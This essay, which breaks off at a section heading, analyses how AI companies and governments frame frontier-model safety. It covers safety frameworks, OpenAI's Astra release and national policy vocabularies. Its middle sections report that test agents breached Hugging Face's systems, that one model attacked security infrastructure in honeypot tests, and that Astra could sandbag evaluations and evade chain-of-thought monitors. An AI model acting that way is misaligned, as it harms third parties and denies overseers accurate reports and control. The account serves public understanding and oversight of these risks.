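# How AI developers and governments frame frontier-model safety in public

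## What is a frame, and which texts are in question?

Framing means emphasizing some parts of a matter over others. Sociologists and communication researchers have studied it for about half a century, though their work on artificial intelligence is newer. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, publish a lot of material on the safety of those models, as do the governments that deal with them. These companies and governments describe the same technology very differently. Depending on the document, they present safety as a problem of testing and engineering, an issue between rival countries, or a question for a few qualified people. People argue about these descriptions because they affect who should act and how.

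### The four functions of a frame

The usual starting point is a definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. To frame something, wrote Entman (1993), in *Framing*, is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and give them more salience, which means making them easier for the audience to notice, find meaning in or remember. The selection promotes one or more of these:

- a definition of the problem: what is going on, and with what costs and benefits
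- a diagnosis of the cause: the people or forces that create the problem
- a moral judgment of that cause and its effects
- a remedy, with a prediction of what it will achieve

Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news about other countries. In this frame, civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, "atheistic aggression" was the moral judgment, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

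A frame in a given text may not perform all four functions. One sentence can perform several of them, and many sentences perform none. Entman thought that what a frame omits could matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, by his account, American political leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and the news covered that argument. Neither side included negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait among its options. Journalists did not treat it as newsworthy, few people heard the case for it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

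Entman located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. He warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience.

The sociologist Erving Goffman had earlier used "frame" in a broader sense. In *Frame Analysis* (1974), he used it for the "schemata of interpretation" with which people recognise what kind of event they are seeing. For example, someone who sees an eye close and open quickly takes it for a blink or a wink, and reacts accordingly. Goffman's frames are largely habits of perception that nobody drafted, whereas Entman's can be features of a message, so a researcher can look for them in a document.

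### Topics, opinions, stories and falsehoods

A topic, such as "AI and biological weapons", is what a text is about. It leaves open whether the problem lies in weak laboratory tests, hostile states or careless companies. Reese (2001), in *Prologue: Framing public life*, objected to news research that reduces an issue to a simple theme, as though labelling and classifying were straightforward.

An opinion is a position for or against something. People can hold opposed opinions within one frame, as did the Americans who wanted war soon and those who wanted more time for sanctions. People can also agree on a policy but frame it differently. For example, two people can both want models tested before release, one because engineers need the measurements and the other because a foreign government might exploit the flaws.

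Unlike a narrative, which puts events in order and has characters and usually an ending, a frame can fit into a single term. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, gave the example of "affirmative action". Once such a term is in general use, a speaker who avoids it risks losing credibility or not being understood.

A frame can also consist entirely of true statements. In an experiment that Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72 percent chose the programme with a certain outcome when the researchers described it as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent did when they described the same outcome as 400 deaths. So fact-checking a company's safety document will not reveal its frame, and finding one doesn't prove that the company lied.

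Sociologists treat frames as shared property, something that circulates among people. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 57 interviews with AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023, with a computational analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They define frames as interpretive schemas that structure collective thinking, and they set framing, which is public, apart from interpretation, which is private. Their material fell into three running disputes: how people create AI, whether an AI system is more like a tool or a mind, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Narratives about AI, such as the one about existential risk, emerge and fade within disputes of this kind. (Sociologists of protest have a further use of the word, for the accounts with which movements recruit supporters.)

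Discourse analysis is broader than frame analysis. It studies how language makes some claims pass for common sense and gives some speakers authority, and critical discourse analysts ask whose power the language builds and justifies. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) takes this approach. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, it examines the argument that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and describes that argument as gaining influence in companies and public bodies. A frame analyst with the same texts would record the problem, cause, judgment and remedy in each, then compare authors or years. The results are easier to compare but usually shallower, and they depend on whether two readers following the coding procedure would record the same frame.

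### A worked example: the extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to society as a whole. The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

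The problem is human extinction, on the scale of the worst things governments already plan for. The word "should" and the comparison with nuclear war imply a moral judgment of sorts, that it would be wrong to neglect the risk, but nobody in particular is blamed.

The cause is missing, because "from AI" names a technology without specifying a mechanism, such as misuse, accident or loss of human control, or identifying who builds, funds or sells the systems. "AI" could be counted as a cause, but one without a responsible actor. The remedy is nearly as empty, since "mitigating" restates the aim and "a global priority" only ranks it. People who wanted a moratorium, a licensing scheme or just more research money could all sign.

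In the press release containing the sentence, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for people to "put guardrails in place and set up institutions", and cited international cooperation over nuclear war as the model. He also listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as risks to deal with now. He named industry among the parties that must confront the danger, not as its source. Whether an analyst finds a remedy in the statement therefore depends on whether they read only the sentence or the whole press release.

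The missing actor has two possible explanations. One is evasion, since three of the signatories ran companies building such systems. The other is that the organisers needed signatures from people who disagreed about causes and solutions, so they left both out. DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the organisers wrote in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Either explanation would lead to the same sentence, so we can't tell from its wording which is right.

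### Three frames for AI safety

Three frames recur in company and government writing about these models. The technical frame treats safety as a measurement and engineering problem to be solved with tests, thresholds and safeguards. A typical heading in *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for its November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, is "Evaluating the safety of frontier AI systems is an open challenge".

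In the geopolitical frame, safety is part of a contest or a bargain between states. Hendrycks used the bargaining version when he said that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war". In the more common contest version, called the race frame, the United States usually needs to stay ahead of China.

The elite frame presents safety as a concern for a small circle of qualified or powerful people. The Center for AI Safety described its signatories as "a historic coalition of AI experts". The news site The Decoder called the same people the "AI elite" in the headline of *Existential risk*. The frame is the same whether the speaker admires the circle, resents it or only reports on it.

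One text can contain all three frames. The Center for AI Safety's release opens with eminent scientists, then uses the engineering metaphor "guardrails", and closes with cooperation between nations. These frames are not equally strong. The technical frame amounts to a single word, and Entman criticised researchers who count such items without asking how prominent each one is. The UK government paper's risk factors also include economic causes that fit none of the three frames well: insufficient incentives for developers to invest in reducing risk, and a possible concentration of market power. The extinction sentence includes no causes of this kind.

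### The kinds of text

The documents come from different authors with different readers in mind.

| Text | Who writes it | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: a policy tying levels of model capability to tests and safeguards | The developer | Regulators, customers, other developers, its own staff |
| System card: an account of one model's tests, limits and safeguards, usually issued at release | The developer | Researchers, business users, journalists |
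| Incident report | The developer, an affected organisation or an outside investigator | Affected parties, authorities, the public |
| Executive's essay | A company's head or founder, under their own name | Policymakers, the industry, general readers |
| Testimony | Executives, academics or officials appearing before a legislature | Legislators, and the public that follows the hearing |
| Consultation response | Companies, trade bodies, campaign groups, individuals | The officials drafting a policy |
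| National strategy | A ministry or a head of government's office | Agencies, industry, foreign governments |
| Law | A legislature | Courts, regulators, the companies it binds |
| Summit declaration or commitment | Government delegations, sometimes with companies | Other governments, the press |

Genre accounts for some of the framing. Technical language reveals little about the writers' priorities in a system card, which consists largely of test results, but it reveals more in a chief executive's essay, where the writer chose it. People who testify or respond to a consultation are answering questions that someone else framed. The name on a document can also mislead. The British discussion paper carries the government's name but includes a notice that it is neither government policy nor the view of the experts who commented on it.

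A statutory definition sets the scope of a law and of an agency's power to enforce it, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. The European Union built part of its AI Act on the term "general-purpose AI", while the British hosts of the 2023 summit preferred "frontier AI".

### The word "frontier"

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, complained that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the British government had let the industry set its agenda. *Frontier AI* (Nerlich, 2023) found older uses of the phrase. The earliest in a news database dated from around 2018, often in Chinese outlets. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported on the science minister Wan Gang's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic articles Nerlich found were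 from 2019, by Chinese researchers writing on medicine and finance. "Frontier" in these texts meant little more than "advanced". Nerlich noted that the phrase's possible Chinese origin needed more research.

The term became associated with danger in July 2023, when Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, a few of them at OpenAI, defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data, which others can adapt to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce after frontier AI and was using a nearly identical definition. On Nerlich's evidence, Stilgoe was wrong about the coinage, but he had a point about the meaning,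 which came to the summit from a paper co-written by OpenAI staff. According to the European University Institute's page *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, the officials behind that year's initiatives also stressed that frontier AI was bringing humankind to a historical turning point.

Many later definitions of a frontier model leave out danger. The commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time, and Schuett, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023, later revised), follows that wording. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold, and extends it to agents and embodied systems built on the models. There is still no agreed definition. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal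 AI Framework for India*, found definitions based on relative capability, capability plus risk, training computation, and mixtures of these. Lawmakers like computation thresholds because they can check them, but the thresholds become outdated. The Institute for Law & AI cites an American export rule of the 1990s for "high-performance computers", whose threshold officials had to update six times within a decade.

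Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues for rejecting the term "frontier AI" because it feeds hype about AI and draws attention from AI's existing harms to hypothetical catastrophes. Ravindran and colleagues record the same objection in their survey of definitions. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, object to the metaphor instead. They cite the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who in 1893 explained American life by westward expansion, and note that historians have generally acknowledged the disastrous consequences of that expansion only in the past thirty years. The magazine Jacobin summarised their essay as saying that technology companies have used the frontiersman's image to declare themselves "accountable to no one and no law".

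The argument for keeping the word "frontier" is that the alternatives describe something else. Schuett explains that "general-purpose AI" emphasizes the breadth of what a model can do, while "foundation model" emphasizes its place in the supply chain. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes "frontier AI" as very helpful for referring to the most advanced models at a given time, but cautions that governance should not stop at those models.

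The hype complaint is strong against the July 2023 definition, which made possible catastrophe part of the term's meaning. It is much weaker against the relative definition, because some model is always the most capable, whatever anyone thinks about extinction. Redefining the term does less to answer Sanders and Schneier, because readers will still bring their associations with the word "frontier". Courts may do so too, since judges in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. The industry's forum and two summits have now used the word, and Entman's remark about "affirmative action" applies to it. A critic who refuses to use it must first explain which models she means.

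## How do developers present safety as a technical matter?

Companies that build frontier models mostly write about safety as a technical matter, and many of them publish safety frameworks. Some critics think this language hides political choices, and others think it makes the companies seem to know more about the dangers than they do. The main reply is that a published threshold gives outsiders something to check.

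### What three companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They searched each company's website for seven terms (harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility) and took the top 25 results for each. By July 2025 they had 75 documents: 38 updates, such as blog posts on new policies, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research pages. They used critical discourse analysis and did not count how often each claim appears.

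The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and assigned it to many groups. OpenAI said in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Google placed companies and developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors", but also asked governments and civil society for guidance. The companies gave users duties too, such as not trusting a system too much. Anthropic invited researchers, policy experts and other companies to help because it could not do the work alone.

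De and colleagues found it much harder to find accountability, which they define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that a model has actually caused. None of the passages they quote names anyone who would face consequences. This alone is weak grounds for suspicion, because a company blog is an odd place to accept legal liability. Google's discussion of liability is better evidence. The company recommended "a cautious approach for governments" and wanted no change to the general rules until thorough research had shown that existing law had failed.

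Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". It argued that burdensome or illogical rules would discredit the ones needed to prevent catastrophes. The companies also supported some binding laws, including requirements to publish their risk policies and test results. De and colleagues interpret these positions as an effort to shape oversight while keeping it light. They may be right, but a company that sincerely wanted narrow and effective laws would make the same arguments.

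All three companies described safety as work that never finishes. OpenAI reported spending more than six months on making GPT-4 safer before release, but said "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it released systems gradually and learned from how people used them. Google promised to monitor its deployed systems, and Anthropic called its approach "still evolving". De and colleagues point out that if nobody can predict how people will misuse a model, a harmful release looks like a lesson rather than a failure. The companies are right that laboratory tests do not predict everything, but learning from releases makes the public part of the test, and the companies said little about who should bear the consequences when it goes badly.

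Developers based their claims to authority on their expertise and closeness to the technology. OpenAI argues in its charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the social effects of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the work people do. When OpenAI set up a safety committee, it named both the members, who included its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the former security officials who would advise them. Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, who ran a national security think tank, had joined the trust that helps guide the company. The technical frame overlaps with the elite frame here, because readers who cannot judge the tests have to rely on the people who can.

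The companies also drew comparisons with older industries. Anthropic compared its evaluations with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. Google cited genetic engineering, IVF, nuclear technology and space exploration. It also described a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet because its maker told it to remove visible dirt quickly, an example of how a machine can follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing. De and colleagues read such comparisons as making AI seem dangerous but manageable with the right procedures. The comparisons are risky for the companies, since readers may ask whether AI developers meet the standards of nuclear power or aviation.

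The study has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They describe their readings as interpretive and do not claim that the results generalise. Two of them coded samples of the documents to settle the categories, then one coded everything, but they don't report how often the two agreed. Google's search ranking determined which pages they saw. Readers also can't tell how common any pattern is, because the researchers don't report how many documents support each claim.

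A bigger problem is that some of the evidence is too old. De and colleagues set out to study companies that make generative AI chatbots, but every quotation they use for Google's views on liability, self-regulation and earlier technologies comes from one white paper, Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*. Their list of texts doesn't date it, but ETCentric's *Google’s AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws* (2019) covered its release in February 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT existed.

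As the trade publication MeriTalk reproduced it, Google wrote that self-regulation and co-regulation "will remain" the most effective approach in most cases, "within the boundaries already set by sector-specific regulation". De and colleagues quote this as "remained" and omit the ending, which makes Google look more hostile to law than it was. Google also wrote that it is "ultimately up to government and civil society to determine the frameworks" for AI. Its list of earlier technologies includes PCBs, a weak example for voluntary norms because the United States banned these industrial chemicals in 1978 after about half a century of production.

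Google conceded in the same white paper that leaving some contentious decisions to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues think the concession strengthened Google's authority over everything else. That may be true, but if claiming authority and disclaiming it both count as building authority, no text could count against the finding. Their observations about Anthropic and OpenAI are better supported, because those quotations mostly concern current kinds of model and the policies that govern them. The Google material is mainly evidence of what one company wanted from governments in 2019.

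### How a framework turns a public question into a measurable one

In a safety framework, a developer takes a question anyone can have an opinion on, whether a model is too dangerous to release, and breaks it into narrower ones that its own staff can answer with tests. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

The first step is to choose the harms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability gets full tracking if the harm it could cause meets five criteria:

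- plausible: OpenAI can identify a route from the capability to the harm
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm
- severe: thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new: nobody could bring the harm about in the same way with the tools available in, for example, 2021
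- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The second criterion treats safety as a technical matter by requiring that a harm be testable. If nobody can build a good test for it, OpenAI puts the capability on a research list at most, however bad the harm might be.

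OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In its summary, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented new pathways. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, with no human involved, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

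On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave evidence for a firmer conclusion. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to write exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 more recent and serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user account to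 full control.

The staff still had to use judgment, because the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems and the results in *Path to Astra* concern a browser, an operating system and V8. OpenAI considered the evidence as a whole and concluded that Astra met the threshold. If that was an error, it was a cautious one, since the designation brought extra obligations. But the designation also certified Astra as a very capable model, so OpenAI had incentives both for and against it.

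The safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built "honeypot" tests, in which a model facing a very hard or impossible task could cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. Without the safeguards that apply in normal use, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the simulations and Astra in none. Outside the model, OpenAI added automatic monitors that can stop a task, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

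The last step is the release decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold. Astra itself failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the forbidden requests in the jailbreak tests. Other layers of protection may have caught some of those, but *Path to Astra* does not specify what overall failure rate would have been too high. OpenAI's leaders therefore still have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

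OpenAI did publish evidence that one of its safeguards had weakened. *Path to Astra* had listed monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, as a layer of protection. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade. Outsiders still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring would have to get before OpenAI held back a release.

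### How OpenAI explained the Hugging Face breach

Technical language is easier to defend in a test report than in an explanation of harm to someone else. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discussed the breach on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and again in *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered the August post. The table codes each account for three of the things a frame can supply.

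| Account | Cause | Responsible party | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Not stated outright; the listed repairs imply weak isolation and incomplete monitoring | Nobody in particular; alignment is a challenge for "the whole field" | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, a pause in some training, more alignment research |
| OpenAI, 1 September | Agents in an evaluation "compromised a third party's systems"; OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented this | Nobody in particular | Training the model to respect limits, monitors that can stop a task, tests modelled on the breach |
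| Axios, 18 August | An unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems | The model, with OpenAI as its owner | OpenAI's changes to its practices and its framework |

OpenAI calls the event "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", which puts the two companies side by side and leaves out who broke into whose systems. Axios called it a breach and grouped it with cases in which the models of OpenAI and other leading developers "escaped safeguards and sandboxes during testing". That wording identifies the victim more clearly, but it makes the model sound like a fugitive and draws attention away from the people who set up the test.

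OpenAI was much more specific about the remedies. It now isolates programs that run model-written code and restricts their internet access. Its earlier monitoring focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The new system checks the model's internal activity at every token, or small unit of text the model produces, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

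These measures are substantial and expensive, but OpenAI applies all of them to itself. Its only promise about outsiders in the August post is that it intends to involve external organisations as its approach develops. Neither post mentions redress for Hugging Face or explains who decided to run the agents without the production safeguards that, by OpenAI's own account, would have stopped them. This fits De and colleagues' finding, from an older sample, that companies took on plenty of responsibility for the future but little accountability for harm already done. However, OpenAI wrote the August post to announce changes and promised a separate technical report on the incident, so its silence there about blame is weaker evidence than it would be in a full account.

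### Do the frameworks claim too much?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers write as though they understood the dangers far better than they do. Their review covers frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between December 2023 and March 2025. It appeared in a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, but the three speak only for themselves.

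Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list and guard against only the risks they can foresee. No company estimates the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, or specifies how much risk it would accept once its safeguards are in place. In the petroleum industry, by contrast, investigators of accidents and near misses have procedures for turning unknown risks into documented ones. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because the capability was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues see poor understanding as a reason for more caution, and wanted Anthropic either to show that the risk from persuasion was below a stated figure or to count it.

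They also object to what the companies infer from tests. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but not that it is unable to, because a later user may find a better way to draw the capability out, and a capable model might hide it. To show how the companies' wording obscures this limit, Collman and colleagues insert the missing qualifications. They add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its baseline safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. Where Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose risks of severe harm", they change this to models that the company assesses to pose such risks.

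OpenAI's more recent documents address part of this. Collman and colleagues reviewed its December 2023 framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025. Under the newer version, if a model can deliberately underperform on a test, testers must find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's abilities. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI prefaced its main claims about the safeguards with "we believe", but it still gave no figure for the remaining risk or the risk it would tolerate.

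Collman and colleagues would accept a guess, provided the company published it and revised it as knowledge improved. They cite NASA, which frequently publishes estimates of the likelihood of catastrophic failure. But a guess about an unprecedented event could look more scientific than it is, and the original complaint was about overconfidence. They would presumably answer that a number is easier to challenge than a word like "sufficiently".

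Sociotechnical critics, whose work De and colleagues summarise, hold that an AI system can't be separated from the institutions and people around it. Edenberg and Wood (2023) argue that treating risks as purely technical can deflect accountability from developers. Lazar and Nelson (2023) ask on whose terms AI safety should proceed, and want wider participation in steering the technology. In these critics' view, choosing what to measure is a political decision that a few engineers and executives make before any test begins.

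OpenAI's five criteria are good evidence for this view. Discrimination against job applicants would probably not meet them, because it is slow, spread across many people and older than the technology. The criteria rank such harms lower without showing indifference to them, since OpenAI notes that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. It defines severity in a footnote. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that much of the response to persuasive AI must come from society, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

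The two groups of critics want different things, though people often cite them together. Collman and colleagues want more measurement, with probabilities for all risks, including unknown ones, while the sociotechnical critics want more people to have a say in what counts as harm. A precise estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would not satisfy Lazar and Nelson if the same executives then decided that the chance was worth taking, and Collman and colleagues would still object if a public assembly approved a model without any estimate. Both groups agree that somebody at each company is already deciding how much danger is acceptable, and that the frameworks make this hard to see.

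### Can outsiders grade the frameworks?

The strongest defence of published frameworks is that people outside the companies can compare them and catch broken promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried this with 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Working at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, they turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company on every criterion and published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

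Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
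| Treatment: safeguards and how well they work | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk there is, and how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |

The peer ceiling is the most useful result because it's harder to argue that a practice is impossible when a competitor has already adopted it. A company can respond to a low score by pointing out that aviation has had decades to develop its practices, which Stelling and colleagues concede. The gap is widest for governance, which requires no new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive responsible for risk.

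Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do, and recorded whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. The scoring was partly subjective, but the researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can see where they disagree.

The results also give the critics a good deal of support. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Collman and colleagues found much the same gaps in a close reading of five frameworks. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues concluded that the current frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote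 its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes OpenAI's 2025 revision, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. By March 2025 it had removed this passage, though it still committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Collman and colleagues could point to the change because both versions were public, and they noted that no other company had made such a promise. Publication therefore helped outsiders check Anthropic's commitments, but it didn't stop the company from changing them. It also put the company that had promised most at a disadvantage, because only Anthropic could be criticised for removing such a promise.

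OpenAI also loosened a commitment. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that the April revision made room for releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. Several companies have rules of this kind, and Stelling and colleagues warn that if each company measures its risk against its competitors, they can all lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

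In a stricter passage of the same framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It held its largest planned run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale training, some of it on Astra. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. In *Path to Astra*, it described the safeguards and judged them sufficient, but did not set out a general standard for all Critical models. By then it had announced that it was rewriting the framework.

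A defender can argue that OpenAI kept its word, because the duty to halt applied only to a model at the Critical level and the safeguards were ready when OpenAI made the designation. A critic can argue that training a model that might be Critical was "further development", and that a list of safeguards is different from a standard. The text supports either reading. This matters more now because under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

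## Do governments mean the same thing by safety?

The governments that signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023 may never have meant the same thing by safety. The signatories, 28 countries including the United States and China, plus the European Union, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. Since then, the British and American governments have dropped the word "safety" from the names of the institutes they set up to study such risks, while China has added loss of control to its official guidance.

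### Counting which words appear together

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary for different things. They compared official policy texts from the three governments, dating from 2023 to 2025. On their reading, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable.

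Their program moved a window 15 tokens wide along the text, one position at a time. A token is a single word, or a fixed phrase such as "conformity assessment" that the researchers' dictionary had fused into one unit. Two tokens inside the same window counted as occurring together. Common words will often do so by accident, so Guo and Zhang scored each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how far a pairing exceeds chance:

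NPMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) × P(y) ) ] ÷ [ −log₂ P(x, y) ]

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they only appear together. Guo and Zhang dropped pairs with negative scores, but kept some links for key words such as "AI" and "safety" based only on raw counts.

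Suppose a text has 1,000 windows, with "safety" in 100 of them, "health" in 50 and both in 20. The two words would appear together in 5 windows by chance, so they co-occur four times as often as expected. The formula's numerator is log₂ 4, or 2, and its denominator is about 5.64, which gives a score of 0.35. Now suppose "robustness" occurs only once in the text, right beside "safety". That one occurrence falls in 15 successive windows, 14 of which contain "safety", and the score is 0.52. Because a single sentence can score higher than a pairing that appears in several places, these scores need checking against the raw counts.

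Guo and Zhang used the links to build a network for each government, then ranked the words in two ways. Degree centrality is the share of other words that a word is linked to, and they took it to show what a government sees as the problem. Eigenvector centrality is high for words linked to other high-scoring words, and they took it to show the mechanisms a government uses.

| | EU | United States | China |
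|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | "generated content" (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" by NPMI | "health" (0.517), "security" (0.319) | "robustness" (0.383), "reliability" (0.342) | "stability" (0.242), "testing" (0.226) |

*Anquan* is the Chinese word for both safety and security. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses it in its own name, where it is translated as "cybersecurity", and in the title of its main AI guidance, where it is translated as "safety". Guo and Zhang see the word's breadth as a sign of a state that doesn't separate technical safety from social order. But the word had both meanings long before AI policy existed, and a fair comparison would have merged "safety" and "security" in the English texts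 too.

### How much text is behind the numbers?

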